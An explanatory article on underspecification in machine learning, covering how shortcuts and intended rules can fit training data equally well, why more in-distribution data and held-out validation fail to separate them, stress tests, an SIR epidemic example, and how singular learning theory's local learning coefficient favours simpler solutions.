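# Underspecification when a shortcut and the intended rule fit the training data equally well

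## What it means for a shortcut and the intended rule to tie

Underspecification is a problem in machine learning in which neither the training data nor any test drawn from the same source determines which rule a model will learn. The intended rule is the input-output rule the designers want the model to follow, both on the training data and elsewhere. A shortcut is a different rule that gives the same or nearly the same answers as the intended rule on the training data but different answers elsewhere. The two rules tie when they fit the training data equally well, and something other than the data then determines which one the model learns. The standard account is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022), first released as a preprint in 2020.

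*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard three-layer, fully connected network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training star was in the top right or bottom left of its image, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network could classify every picture correctly by shape or by location. It could also count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also do well on new pictures with the same layout. But if a star appears in the top left, the shape rule gives "star" and the location rule gives "moon". The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

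### Risk, and the predictors that share it

A predictor is a function f that takes an input x, such as an image, and returns an answer f(x). A loss ℓ scores that answer against the correct label y, and lower is better. If P is the training distribution, the probability distribution from which the training examples come, then a predictor's risk is its average loss over P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

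Developers estimate the risk by setting aside some examples from P, training on the others, and measuring the loss on the ones they set aside. This held-out test is in-distribution, and inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution.

D'Amour and colleagues use the word pipeline for the full procedure of training and validating a predictor, and call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong held-out performance. Their 2020 preprint defines F as the set of all predictors that a given model can represent, and F* as the subset whose risk is as low as training can get it, apart from negligible differences. Training returns one member of F*. A good held-out score shows that the predictor is in F*, but not which member it is. If the members disagree outside P, the model's behaviour there depends on details of the procedure that nobody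 chose for that purpose. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a summary for a wider audience, describes the problem as a gap between the requirements that practitioners have in mind and the ones that the pipeline enforces.

For example, suppose each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, the label equals x₁, and x₂ happens to equal x₁ in every training example. A linear predictor w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ then has zero training loss whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The set of solutions, F*, is a line that contains the intended rule at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0), the shortcut at (0, 1), and blends of the two in between. On a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the intended rule returns 1, the shortcut returns 0, and the blends return values in between.

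Which rules belong to F* depends on the model as well as the data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network would not have learned the location shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position in an image. Both rules would still fit the stars and moons, but the pipeline could no longer return the one based on location.

### When the shortcut fits better

Researchers have not settled on a formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three in current use: a feature that gives high accuracy in-distribution but fails when the distribution shifts, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that is brittle under adversarial changes to the input. All three include both shortcuts that only match the intended rule on the training distribution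 and shortcuts that beat it. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish the two. If the shortcut has lower risk than the intended rule, the training objective itself conflicts with what the designers want, and they class the resulting failure as structural. In a tie, the data lack the cases that would distinguish the rules, but the objective does not conflict with the designers' intent.

Surgical ink is the preprint's example of a structural conflict. Doctors draw on the skin around lesions that already look suspicious. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports an experiment on 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. The researchers photographed each lesion with and without violet marker and gave the pictures to a neural network approved in Europe as a medical device. Without ink, the network correctly classified 84.1% of the moles (90)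 as benign. With ink, it correctly classified 45.8% (49). Cropping the ink out of the pictures raised the figure to 97.2%.

The researchers suggest that ink was more common around melanomas in the network's training set of more than 120,000 images, though they did not check this. If they are right, the ink reflected a doctor's suspicion and gave information about the diagnosis that the lesion's appearance did not. A predictor that used the ink would then have had a lower risk than one that ignored it.

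Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, measured a conflict of this kind. Their models predict how two optimisation algorithms will compare on a given mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so a sound predictor should ignore the size of the solutions' scores. On ordinary held-out problems, a model with size-dependent features reached an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.85, against 0.66 for a model that received only ranks. The researchers then stretched the scores without changing their order. R² fell to 0.23 for the model with size-dependent features and stayed at 0.66 for the rank-based model.

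### Why a tie makes identical training runs differ

A structural conflict should produce the same failure in every well-trained model. If x₁ in the two-feature example were instead a noisy measurement of the label, while x₂ still equaled the label throughout training, the loss would have a single minimum at (0, 1). Training would end there from any starting point.

In the original version, where the tie is exact, the loss depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Here it changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value. That value comes from the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. A run that starts with a difference of 0.4 ends at (0.7, 0.3),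 and a run that starts with −0.4 ends at (0.3, 0.7), both with zero loss.

Retraining with several seeds is therefore a way to detect ties, and D'Amour and colleagues used it on medical imaging models, among others. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) gives a recent example from speech recognition. Across six seeds, a model's word error rate varied by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the collection used in training, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The seed with the best LibriSpeech score did worst on Common Voice. All six runs started from the same weights, so the seeds changed only the order of the data and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training (dropout).

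Getting the same rule from every seed does not rule out a tie, because the model or the training method may favour that rule every time. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that this happens in a two-layer network. The intended rule there is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and a simple linear feature also predicts the label. When the linear feature's correlation with the label is as strong as it can be, that feature always comes to dominate.

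Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained robot policies on two tasks and filmed each task from its own viewpoint, so that both the written instruction and the camera angle identified the task. They then tested the policies by pairing each instruction with the other task's viewpoint. The pretrained vision-language model inside a policy strongly affected which cue the policy followed. The SmolVLA policy showed no shortcut behaviour, but replacing its vision-language model with PaliGemma and training on the same data produced the most shortcut-prone variant of that policy.

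### Exact ties, near ties and ties in accuracy

Two rules can tie exactly in two ways. They may give the same answer on every input that P can produce, in which case they tie under any loss and no amount of held-out data will distinguish them. Or they may make errors on different inputs but have the same average loss, in which case breaking down the held-out results by input would show the difference.

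Exact agreement is probably rare outside constructed datasets, since large collections tend to contain a few odd cases. In a near tie, the risks differ by too little to matter at the sample size in use. Suppose two rules disagree on one image in 10,000. A held-out set of 5,000 images has about a 61% chance of containing no such image, while a set of a million will contain about a hundred. The rule with the lower risk does not necessarily win a near tie. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes how Bayesian learning from a small sample can favour a slightly worse solution if it is simpler, as measured by the local learning coefficient.

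Published comparisons often give accuracy, the share of correct answers, but training uses gradient descent to minimise a loss. For classifiers, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A model that always gives the correct label a probability of 99% ties in accuracy with one that always gives it 90%, because both are always right, but their losses are 0.01 and 0.105.

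Two models can also have nearly the same loss but different accuracy. With two possible labels, a model that always assigns 60% probability to the correct one has a cross-entropy loss of 0.51 and makes no mistakes. A model that assigns the correct label 99% on 89 inputs out of 100 and 1% on the other 11 has almost the same loss but is wrong 11% of the time. If the labels contain no noise, the loss of two perfectly accurate rules can approach zero as their predictions become more confident, so a tie in accuracy can become a tie in loss in the limit. One rule may still have a much lower loss for much of the training.

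### Stress tests

A stress test evaluates a model on inputs chosen to make the tied rules give different answers. The preprint distinguishes three kinds, and *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) adopts the same three for clinical models.

- A stratified evaluation breaks results down by subgroup, for example a dermatology model's accuracy by skin type. If it uses only the ordinary held-out set, it can separate only rules that already disagree somewhere inside P.
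- A shifted evaluation draws its inputs from another distribution, such as photographs with added blur or retinal images from a type of camera absent from training.
- A contrastive evaluation changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output changes. Photographing the same mole with and without ink is a test of this kind, and it gives the most direct evidence about which feature a model uses.

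Someone has to guess the rival rule before designing any of these. For example, stars and moons of random sizes would rule out pixel counting but not the location rule.

### An epidemic that fits two forecasts

The preprint also works through a tie that needs no neural network. The SIR model, a standard description of epidemics, divides a population into the susceptible share S, the infected share I and the removed share R, who have recovered or died. It has two parameters. The transmission rate β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Infections then change at the rate

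dI/dt = βSI − I/D.

At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and we can learn little else from the early data. Very different pairs of β and D give the same rate, so the pair a fitting procedure returns depends on arbitrary choices such as its starting point.

The later course of the epidemic depends on the product βD, the basic reproduction number, which is the average number of people whom one case infects at the outset. Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, derives the largest share of the population infected at any one time. Writing r for the reproduction number, and starting from very few infections, it is 1 − (1 + ln r)/r. Two pairs with the same early growth give these forecasts:

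| | β = 0.3, D = 10 | β = 0.7, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reproduction number βD | 3 | 1.4 |
| Peak share infected at once | 30% | 4.5% |
| Share ever infected | 94% | 51% |
| Early growth rate if β halves | 0.05 | −0.15 |

In both cases, infections initially double about every three and a half days. A hospital planner who picks the wrong pair will misjudge the peak by a factor of more than six. The last row is in effect a stress test, in which a lockdown that halves transmission slows the epidemic with the longer infectious period and ends the one with the shorter period.

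The tie is only approximate. As fewer people remain susceptible, growth slows at a pace that depends on β and D separately, so we could eventually distinguish the pairs with perfect data. But when one person in a thousand is infected, the two growth rates differ by only about 0.002 per day, or 1% of their value. Clum and Mixon (2020), in *Parameter estimation in the SIR model from early infections*, expect noise in real case counts to hide a difference this small.

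The difficulty also arises with real diseases. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) shows that the same early growth rate fits infectious periods of 14, 28 and 42 days, with reproduction numbers of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 respectively. The reproduction number equals 1 plus the infectious period times the growth rate, so a separate clinical measurement of how long patients stay infectious would identify the correct reproduction number. More case counts from the same early weeks would mostly make the growth rate estimate more precise.

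## Why more data from the same distribution does not favour the intended rule

More data usually helps to settle which of two hypotheses is right. When a shortcut and the intended rule tie, more data from the training distribution does not help, and Bayes' theorem shows why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives a form of the theorem that compares two hypotheses directly. For an intended rule A, a shortcut B and n independent labelled examples, it becomes

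P(A | data) / P(B | data) = P(A) / P(B) × p_A(y₁ | x₁) / p_B(y₁ | x₁) × … × p_A(yₙ | xₙ) / p_B(yₙ | xₙ).

The left side is the posterior odds, the ratio of A's probability to B's given the data. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the same ratio before any data. Each remaining factor is the probability of one observed label under A divided by its probability under B. The data affect the odds only through the product of these remaining factors, which is called the likelihood ratio.

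The encyclopedia's example is a coin that lands heads 72 times in 100 tosses. Suppose we first think a fair coin is 100 times as plausible as one that lands heads three-quarters of the time. Each head multiplies the odds on the fair coin by 2/3 and each tail doubles them. After 100 tosses the odds are about 178 to 1 against the fair coin, so a modest amount of data has overturned a strong prior.

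Now suppose that A and B give the same probability to every label that the training distribution can produce. Every factor in the likelihood ratio is then 1, so their product is 1 for any n. If the odds start at 4 to 1 in favour of the shortcut, they are still 4 to 1 after ten billion examples. Bayesian convergence theorems do not rule this out. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies only to rival hypotheses that the evidence can distinguish.

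*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two rules fit the training data equally well. Each training example gave two numbers, y − 2 and y + 2, and the answer y, so the model could get the answer by adding 2 to the first number or subtracting 2 from the second. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 200 such examples. They then tested it on pairs for which the rules give different answers, such as 17 and 5, where the answers are 19 and 3. The model added 2 to the first number in 65.3% of cases and subtracted 2 from the second in 34.7%. Since the training examples fit both rules equally well, the split must come from the model's earlier training and the fine-tuning procedure. Another million examples built from the same formula would also fit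 both rules equally well.

### Ties that do not leave the odds unchanged

The argument holds only if the two rules give each label the same probability, and rules that give the same answers may not do this. If the intended rule always gives the correct label a probability of 90% and the shortcut always gives it 99%, each example multiplies the odds of the shortcut over the intended rule by 1.1, and 100 examples multiply them by almost 14,000.

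Two rules can also have the same average loss while making mistakes on different inputs. Suppose there are two possible labels, each rule gives its chosen label a probability of 90%, and each is wrong on a different 1% of inputs. The rules then disagree on 2% of inputs, and each disagreement multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of the rule that is right on that input. In 10,000 examples there will be about 200 disagreements, which will rarely split evenly. A typical imbalance of 14 gives odds of more than 10 trillion to 1, and chance determines which rule those odds favour. More data typically makes the odds more extreme, but they remain as likely to favour the shortcut as the intended rule.

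### Why held-out validation cannot choose between tied rules

If two rules give the same probability to every label, they have the same loss on each held-out example and therefore the same average loss. A larger held-out set only gives a more precise estimate of that shared average.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) applies this to the usual practice of choosing the architecture and training settings by held-out performance. Trying more candidate models adds no information about how they behave on other distributions. The paper concludes that in-distribution performance cannot be used to select models for out-of-distribution performance without further assumptions.

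One experiment used collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house-number digit, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four matched the label, so a network could classify every collage correctly using any one of them. After standard training, the network scored 99.8% when only the handwritten digit matched the label, and about 50%, or chance, when only one of the other pictures did. An ordinary validation set, in which all four pictures still matched, would not have revealed that the network relied on the handwritten digit.

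The collages are not an exact tie, however, because the small network in the experiment could not recognise the four pictures equally well. Even when trained on data where only the vehicle matched the label, it reached just 68.6% accuracy. For that network, relying on the handwritten digit fits the data better than relying on the vehicle, so validation would favour the digit.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports a near tie between predictors trained on real genetic data. Many genetic variants are so closely correlated that a model can replace one with another and lose almost no accuracy. The researchers grouped such variants into clusters and built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each using a different set of variants to represent the clusters. They trained the predictors on mostly British participants in the UK Biobank, a large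 medical database. All 1,000 performed similarly on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.135, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Choosing the predictor that scored best on British participants would therefore have been only slightly better than choosing at random for participants from other backgrounds.

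A small labelled sample from the new distribution can be much more useful. Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect tumours in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Accuracy on held-out images from the training hospitals did not correlate with accuracy on the test images, which came from other hospitals. The researchers then set aside 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, and found that accuracy on these had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the full test set. But the best classifier for one group of new hospitals was typically not the best for another, so a sample like this mainly helps with the distribution it comes from.

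Camelyon17 is part of the dataset collection described in *WILDS* (2020). The collection provides training data from several sources and a validation set from a different distribution. Excluding two datasets with small test groups, the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6% out-of-distribution and 2.0% in-distribution. *WILDS* suggests that the varied data may explain the small gap between the two. Despite these averages, accuracy on Camelyon17 varied widely between seeds, as Teney and colleagues point out.

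### When the rules only seem to tie

Two rules may agree on every training example only because the sample is too small. If they disagree on a fraction p of the distribution, the probability that they agree on all n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs on which the rules disagree | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 10 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | effectively 0 |
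| 1 in a million | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

More data from the same distribution solves the problem in the first two rows, although the second may need millions of examples. It never helps in the last row. D'Amour and colleagues relate this case to a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference for data in which some relevant combination of features cannot appear. If the two rules agree on all of 100,000 examples, we cannot tell whether p is zero or one in a million.

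A few disagreements between the shortcut and the intended rule may not change what a network learns. If the rules disagree on one example in a million, 10 million examples will contain about ten disagreements. Suppose that in those cases the intended rule gives the correct label a probability of 99% and the shortcut gives it 1%. Each disagreement then multiplies the odds in favour of the intended rule by 99, so ten are overwhelming evidence for anyone choosing between the two fixed rules. But a network trained by gradient descent minimises average loss, and the shortcut's ten mistakes add only about 0.000005 to that average. Training might leave them uncorrected, or the network might memorise the ten exceptions and follow the shortcut everywhere else.

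*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that ten models trained only on labels agreed with one another more often as the dataset grew. The researchers interpret this as the models slowly inferring the true reasons for the labels. That is plausible if the larger datasets contained cases where the shortcut and the intended rule predict different labels. But growing agreement alone is weak evidence, since every run may learn the same shortcut.

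Larger datasets also tend to come with larger models, which can preserve the ambiguity. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network with random, fixed weights in the first layer and a trained second layer. They let the numbers of examples, neurons and input features grow together in fixed proportions. Two such networks with different random first layers end up with the same in-distribution error. But a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one network, can triple its error and leave the other's almost unchanged.

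### A model with two weights

Adding noise and a prior to the earlier linear example with two features shows exactly which quantities the data determine. Let z be the feature that the intended rule uses and s the feature that the shortcut uses. The model assumes that

label = w₁s + w₂z + noise,

where the noise is normally distributed with variance 1. The intended rule is (w₁, w₂) = (0, 1) and the shortcut is (1, 0). Throughout training s equals z, with a mean square of 1. The prior on each weight is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1.

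Since s and z are always equal, we can write x for both, and the label becomes (w₁ + w₂)x plus noise. It helps to replace the two weights with their scaled sum and difference:

u = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and v = (w₁ − w₂)/√2.

Before training, u and v are independent, each with variance 1. The label is √2·ux plus noise, so it does not depend on v. Precision is 1 divided by the variance. With normal noise and a normal prior, each example adds 2x² to the precision of u, or 2 on average, and nothing to the precision of v. After n examples, the variance of u is about 1/(1 + 2n), while the variance of v is still 1.

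| Ordinary examples | Variance of u | Variance of v | Average estimate of (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 10 | 0.048 | 1 | (0.476, 0.476) |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 1 | (0.4998, 0.4998) |
| 1 million | 0.0000005 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The estimate converges to (1/2, 1/2), midway between the shortcut and the intended rule. When s and z are equal, its predictions are almost perfect. On a new input with s = 1 and z = 0, it predicts 1/2, where the intended rule gives 0 and the shortcut gives 1. The posterior reflects this ambiguity, since the 95% range for w₁ runs from about −0.9 to 1.9 even with unlimited data. A single trained model would give one prediction without showing that uncertainty.

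Statisticians call v nonidentified, because the probability of the data does not depend on it. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, shows that Bayesian methods still work in such models if the prior is a proper probability distribution. However, the data do not change the distributions of some quantities.

The data can still change our beliefs about each weight separately. In the example, the estimate of w₁ moves from 0 to 1/2 and its variance falls from 1 to 1/2. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) explains how this can happen. Given the sum of the weights, which the data identify, the data add nothing about how to divide it. But if the prior links a nonidentified quantity to an identified one, learning about the identified quantity also changes our beliefs about the nonidentified one.

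For example, suppose the prior variance of w₂ is 4 and that of w₁ is still 1. The estimate then moves towards (0.2, 0.8) as data accumulates, which is much closer to the intended rule. Swapping the two variances would move it towards (0.8, 0.2) with the same data. The examples determine only that the weights add up to 1, so the division between them depends on the prior. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* notes that the prior still has an effect in large samples when the data only partly identify a model, and therefore considers a range of priors that fit the data equally well instead of relying on one.

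### What one distinguishing example does

Now add k examples with s = 1, z = 0 and label 0, as the intended rule requires. When n is large, the ordinary examples force w₁ + w₂ to be almost exactly 1, so w₂ is 1 − w₁. The most probable value of w₁ is then the one that minimises

w₁² + (1 − w₁)² + kw₁².

The first two terms come from the prior, and the third is the squared error on the new examples. Setting the derivative to zero gives w₁ = 1/(2 + k). One distinguishing example moves the estimate from 1/2 to 1/3, which no amount of ordinary data could do. Eight examples move it to 0.1, and 98 move it to 0.01.

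The result does not depend on the number of ordinary examples, because they do not favour any particular division of the weights. A hundred distinguishing examples therefore have the same effect among ten thousand ordinary ones as among ten billion.

If the shortcut fits better than the intended rule, which is a structural conflict, the number of distinguishing examples needed grows with the dataset, whereas a fixed number is enough in a tie. Suppose z contains a small measurement error with variance 0.01, while s still matches the noise-free part of the label exactly. With 10,000 ordinary examples, w₁ rises to about 0.99, and bringing it back to 1/2 takes about 100 distinguishing examples. With a million ordinary examples, doing so takes about 10,000 distinguishing examples.

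Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, studied the value of varied data in a more general linear model. Their data come from several environments, which are sets of examples collected under different conditions. The intended features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while the spurious features can relate to it differently. The spurious features also carry extra information about the label, so a predictor that uses them fits better than one that ignores them. The task is to find the intended features by looking for relationships that stay constant.

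If the spurious relationship is the same in every environment, the researchers prove that no sample size is enough to tell the two kinds of feature apart. When the environments differ sufficiently, the number of examples needed from each is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how much the spurious features vary between environments, so halving γ quadruples the number needed.

In simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of intended features the method found, from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased that share from 70% to 100%, presumably because those environments already differed enough for extra examples to help.

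### Rules that occupy a region of parameters

The likelihood-ratio argument treats each rule as a single fixed hypothesis. In a neural network, many parameter settings can produce the same rule or nearly the same rule, so a rule corresponds to a region of parameters. To compare two regions, we have to average the likelihood over each one, weighted by the prior. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) calls this average the marginal likelihood.

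For example, a city recorded 49,581 boys among 98,451 births. One hypothesis fixes the probability of a boy at 0.5, and a second treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely in advance. The second includes the best-fitting value, about 0.504, but its marginal likelihood is about 19 times lower than the first's because most of the values it allows fit very badly.

More data can shift the odds between two hypotheses even when their best fits are equally good. If exactly half the births were boys, 0.5 would be the best value both for a hypothesis that fixes the probability of a boy at 0.5 and for one that allows any value. The data would still favour the fixed value, by a factor of about 8 after 100 births and about 80 after 10,000, because more of the other values would become implausible as the births accumulated.

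Two regions of a network's parameter space can contain solutions with equal loss, yet their relative posterior weight can still change as the number of training examples, n, grows, because a difference in complexity adds a term proportional to log n to the log odds. This term favours whichever rule is simpler for the network to represent, which may be the shortcut or the intended rule.

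## How complexity decides between solutions with equal loss

The log n term comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in neural networks and similar models. In this theory, a solution's complexity depends on how far its parameters can change before the fit gets noticeably worse. If two solutions have equal loss, the one whose parameters can change more gains posterior weight as data accumulate.

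### Singular models

A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the loss rises with the square of the distance in every direction around the best parameters. A model that lacks either property is singular. Neural networks are singular because many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, if all the weights leading out of a neuron are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without affecting the output (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*).

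The best parameters form a single point in a regular model, but in a singular model they can form a line, a surface or several surfaces that cross. The earlier linear model with two weights is singular, since its loss is the same everywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. The number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity for singular models because some of the parameters can vary freely.

### The local learning coefficient

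Let L(w) be the expected loss on the training distribution at parameters w, and let w* be a local minimum. Some parameters near w* have a loss within ε of the minimum. Call their total volume, weighted by the prior, V(ε). As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The multiplicity m is a whole number, often 1, and c is a constant. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as ε decreases, so many nearby parameters fit almost as well as w*. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) describe λ as the number of bits needed to find a parameter with half the excess loss, since halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ) when m = 1.

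Four excess losses on a square, with both parameters running from −1 to 1, give these values:

| Excess loss | Parameters within ε of the minimum | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² | A strip of half-width ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂² | A disc of radius ε^(1/2) | 1 | 1 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | A patch with a radius of about ε^(1/4) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | A cross along both axes | 1/2 (at the centre) | 2 (at the centre) |

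For ε = 0.0001, the strip takes up 1% of the square and the disc about 0.008%.

In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but in a singular model it is often much lower. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives an exact formula for λ in linear networks of any depth. A network with ten inputs, ten hidden units, ten outputs and no bias terms has 200 weights, and a regular model with that many parameters would have λ = 100. For this network, the formula gives λ = 37.5 if the function to be learned is zero everywhere, 40 if it has rank 1 (only one direction in the input affects the output), 47 if it has rank 5 and 50 if it has rank 10.

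Aoyagi also proves that λ does not depend on the prior, as long as the prior density at the solution is positive. *Patterning* and *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) both use the local definition of λ, which applies to any local minimum. This matters because training rarely reaches a global minimum. Smooth changes of coordinates do not change λ, but changing the architecture or the training distribution can.

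The coefficient λ belongs to a setting of the parameters, and two settings that implement the same rule can have different values of λ. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) shows this for Turing machines, an idealised model of computer programs. Two programs that give the same outputs can have different local geometry, so Bayesian learning can favour one over the other. Built-in error correction limits how large a program's λ can be, so a longer program may be simpler in this sense than a shorter one. With enough data, most of a rule's posterior weight lies near its implementations with the lowest λ.

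### The free energy of a solution

To compare solutions A and B, we need the posterior weight of the region around each. Let U be one of these regions, L_n(w) the average loss on n training examples, and φ(w) the prior density. Here the loss is cross-entropy, and all logarithms are natural. Before normalisation, the posterior weight of U is

Z_n(U) = ∫ exp(−n · L_n(w)) · φ(w) dw, taken over U.

The free energy F_n(U) is −log Z_n(U), so a lower free energy means more posterior weight. Watanabe proved that, as n grows,

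F_n(U) = n · L_n(w*) + λ · log n − (m − 1) · log log n + a bounded term.

The first term measures how well the solution fits the data, the second penalizes complexity, and the third is a small correction for multiplicity. The bounded term does not grow with n, but it varies with the sample and depends on the prior.

The expression for V(ε) explains the middle two terms. Parameters with excess loss far above 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral because of the exponential. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−n · L_n(w*)) times the volume of parameters whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum. That volume is proportional to n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m − 1), and taking minus the logarithm of the integral gives the expansion.

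The theorem assumes independent examples, a loss that is an analytic function of the parameters (locally equal to a power series), and a limit on how much the loss differences vary between examples. It applies to Bayesian learning and does not show whether gradient descent selects the same solutions.

Subtracting one free energy from the other gives the log odds:

log [P(A | data) / P(B | data)] = n · (L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) · log n + (m_A − m_B) · log log n + a bounded term,

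where L_A and L_B are the two solutions' average losses on the training examples. If these are equal, the first term is zero. The odds in favour of A then grow roughly as n^(λ_B − λ_A).

### What this changes about ties

When two solutions with equal loss are regions of parameters, more data from the training distribution shifts the posterior towards the one with the smaller λ, whether that is the shortcut or the intended rule. The shift continues for as long as data are added. If the solutions are instead two fixed rules, more data leaves the odds between them unchanged.

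Parameter settings near each solution produce small errors, which can be detected with more data. The data therefore show how precisely each solution's parameters must be set, but not which rule is correct outside the training distribution.

In the linear model with two weights, every solution on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 has λ = 1/2. Their log n terms cancel, so the prior still determines which solution is preferred.

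### An example with two parameters

Suppose the excess loss is w₁² near solution A and w₁² + w₂² near solution B, where w₁ and w₂ are measured from the solution being considered. Zero excess loss requires w₁ = 0 in both cases. Near B it also requires w₂ = 0, whereas near A w₂ can take any value from −1 to 1. λ is therefore 1/2 for A and 1 for B, as the first table shows.

The integral near A is 2 · √(π/n) and the integral near B is π/n, so if the prior density is the same around both, the odds in favour of A are 2 · √(n/π).

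| Training examples | Odds in favour of A |
|---|---|
| 100 | 11 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 113 to 1 |
| 1 million | 1,128 to 1 |
| 100 million | 11,284 to 1 |

Going from 10,000 to 1 million examples multiplies the odds by 100 raised to the power of the gap in λ. The gap here is ½, so the odds grow by a factor of 10. A gap of 1 would multiply them by 100, and a gap of 5 by 10¹⁰. Gaps this large are plausible even in small networks. In the linear network with 200 weights, λ differs by 7 between functions of rank 1 and rank 5. Those two functions would not have equal loss if the inputs varied in every direction, so the example only illustrates how large the gap can be.

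### A theorem about equally good explanations

Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, applies the theory to economics, where people often have to choose between explanations that fit their experience equally well. He proves that a Bayesian learner's posterior concentrates on the best-fitting parameters with the smallest λ. The posterior probability outside any neighbourhood of those parameters falls at least as fast as some power of 1/n. The theorem requires a bounded parameter space and a smooth prior that is positive everywhere. It also requires all the best-fitting parameters to give the same probabilities for the observed outcomes.

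In his main example, a worker tries to explain a poor record by her ability q and her circumstances c, both between 0 and 1. Her model predicts two measures of success with averages q(c − d) and q(q − c), where d is a fixed threshold, and both measures turn out to be zero on average. One explanation is that she has no ability, so q = 0 and c can be anything. The other is that she has some ability but her circumstances cancel it out, which requires both q and c to equal d. The excess loss is

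½ · q² · [(c − d)² + (q − c)²].

It behaves like the strip near the first explanation and like the disc near the second. The worker therefore becomes convinced that she has no ability, with odds that grow as √n, even though her experience would be the same if the other explanation were true. A less demanding job would distinguish the two explanations, because someone with ability would produce something there.

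Jin also derives a formula for λ when an explanation needs c separate conditions to hold exactly. If the excess loss grows with the power 2ρ of the amount by which a condition fails, that condition adds 1/(2ρ) to λ. In the usual quadratic case, ρ = 1 and λ is half the number of conditions. A condition with a larger ρ adds less to λ because it only has to hold approximately.

The explanation with fewer conditions is not always favored. Suppose the worker's model instead uses q(c − d)^k and q(q − c)^k. The explanation based on circumstances needs two conditions, as before, but its λ is now 1/k, while the explanation based on ability still has a λ of 1/2. The two tie when k = 2, and the explanation based on circumstances is favored when k is 3 or more.

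### When λ is equal as well

If two solutions have the same loss and λ, the odds in favor of the one with the higher multiplicity m grow slowly with the number of training examples n. A difference of 1 in m multiplies the odds by log n, so going from 10,000 to 1 million examples increases them by a factor of only 1.5.

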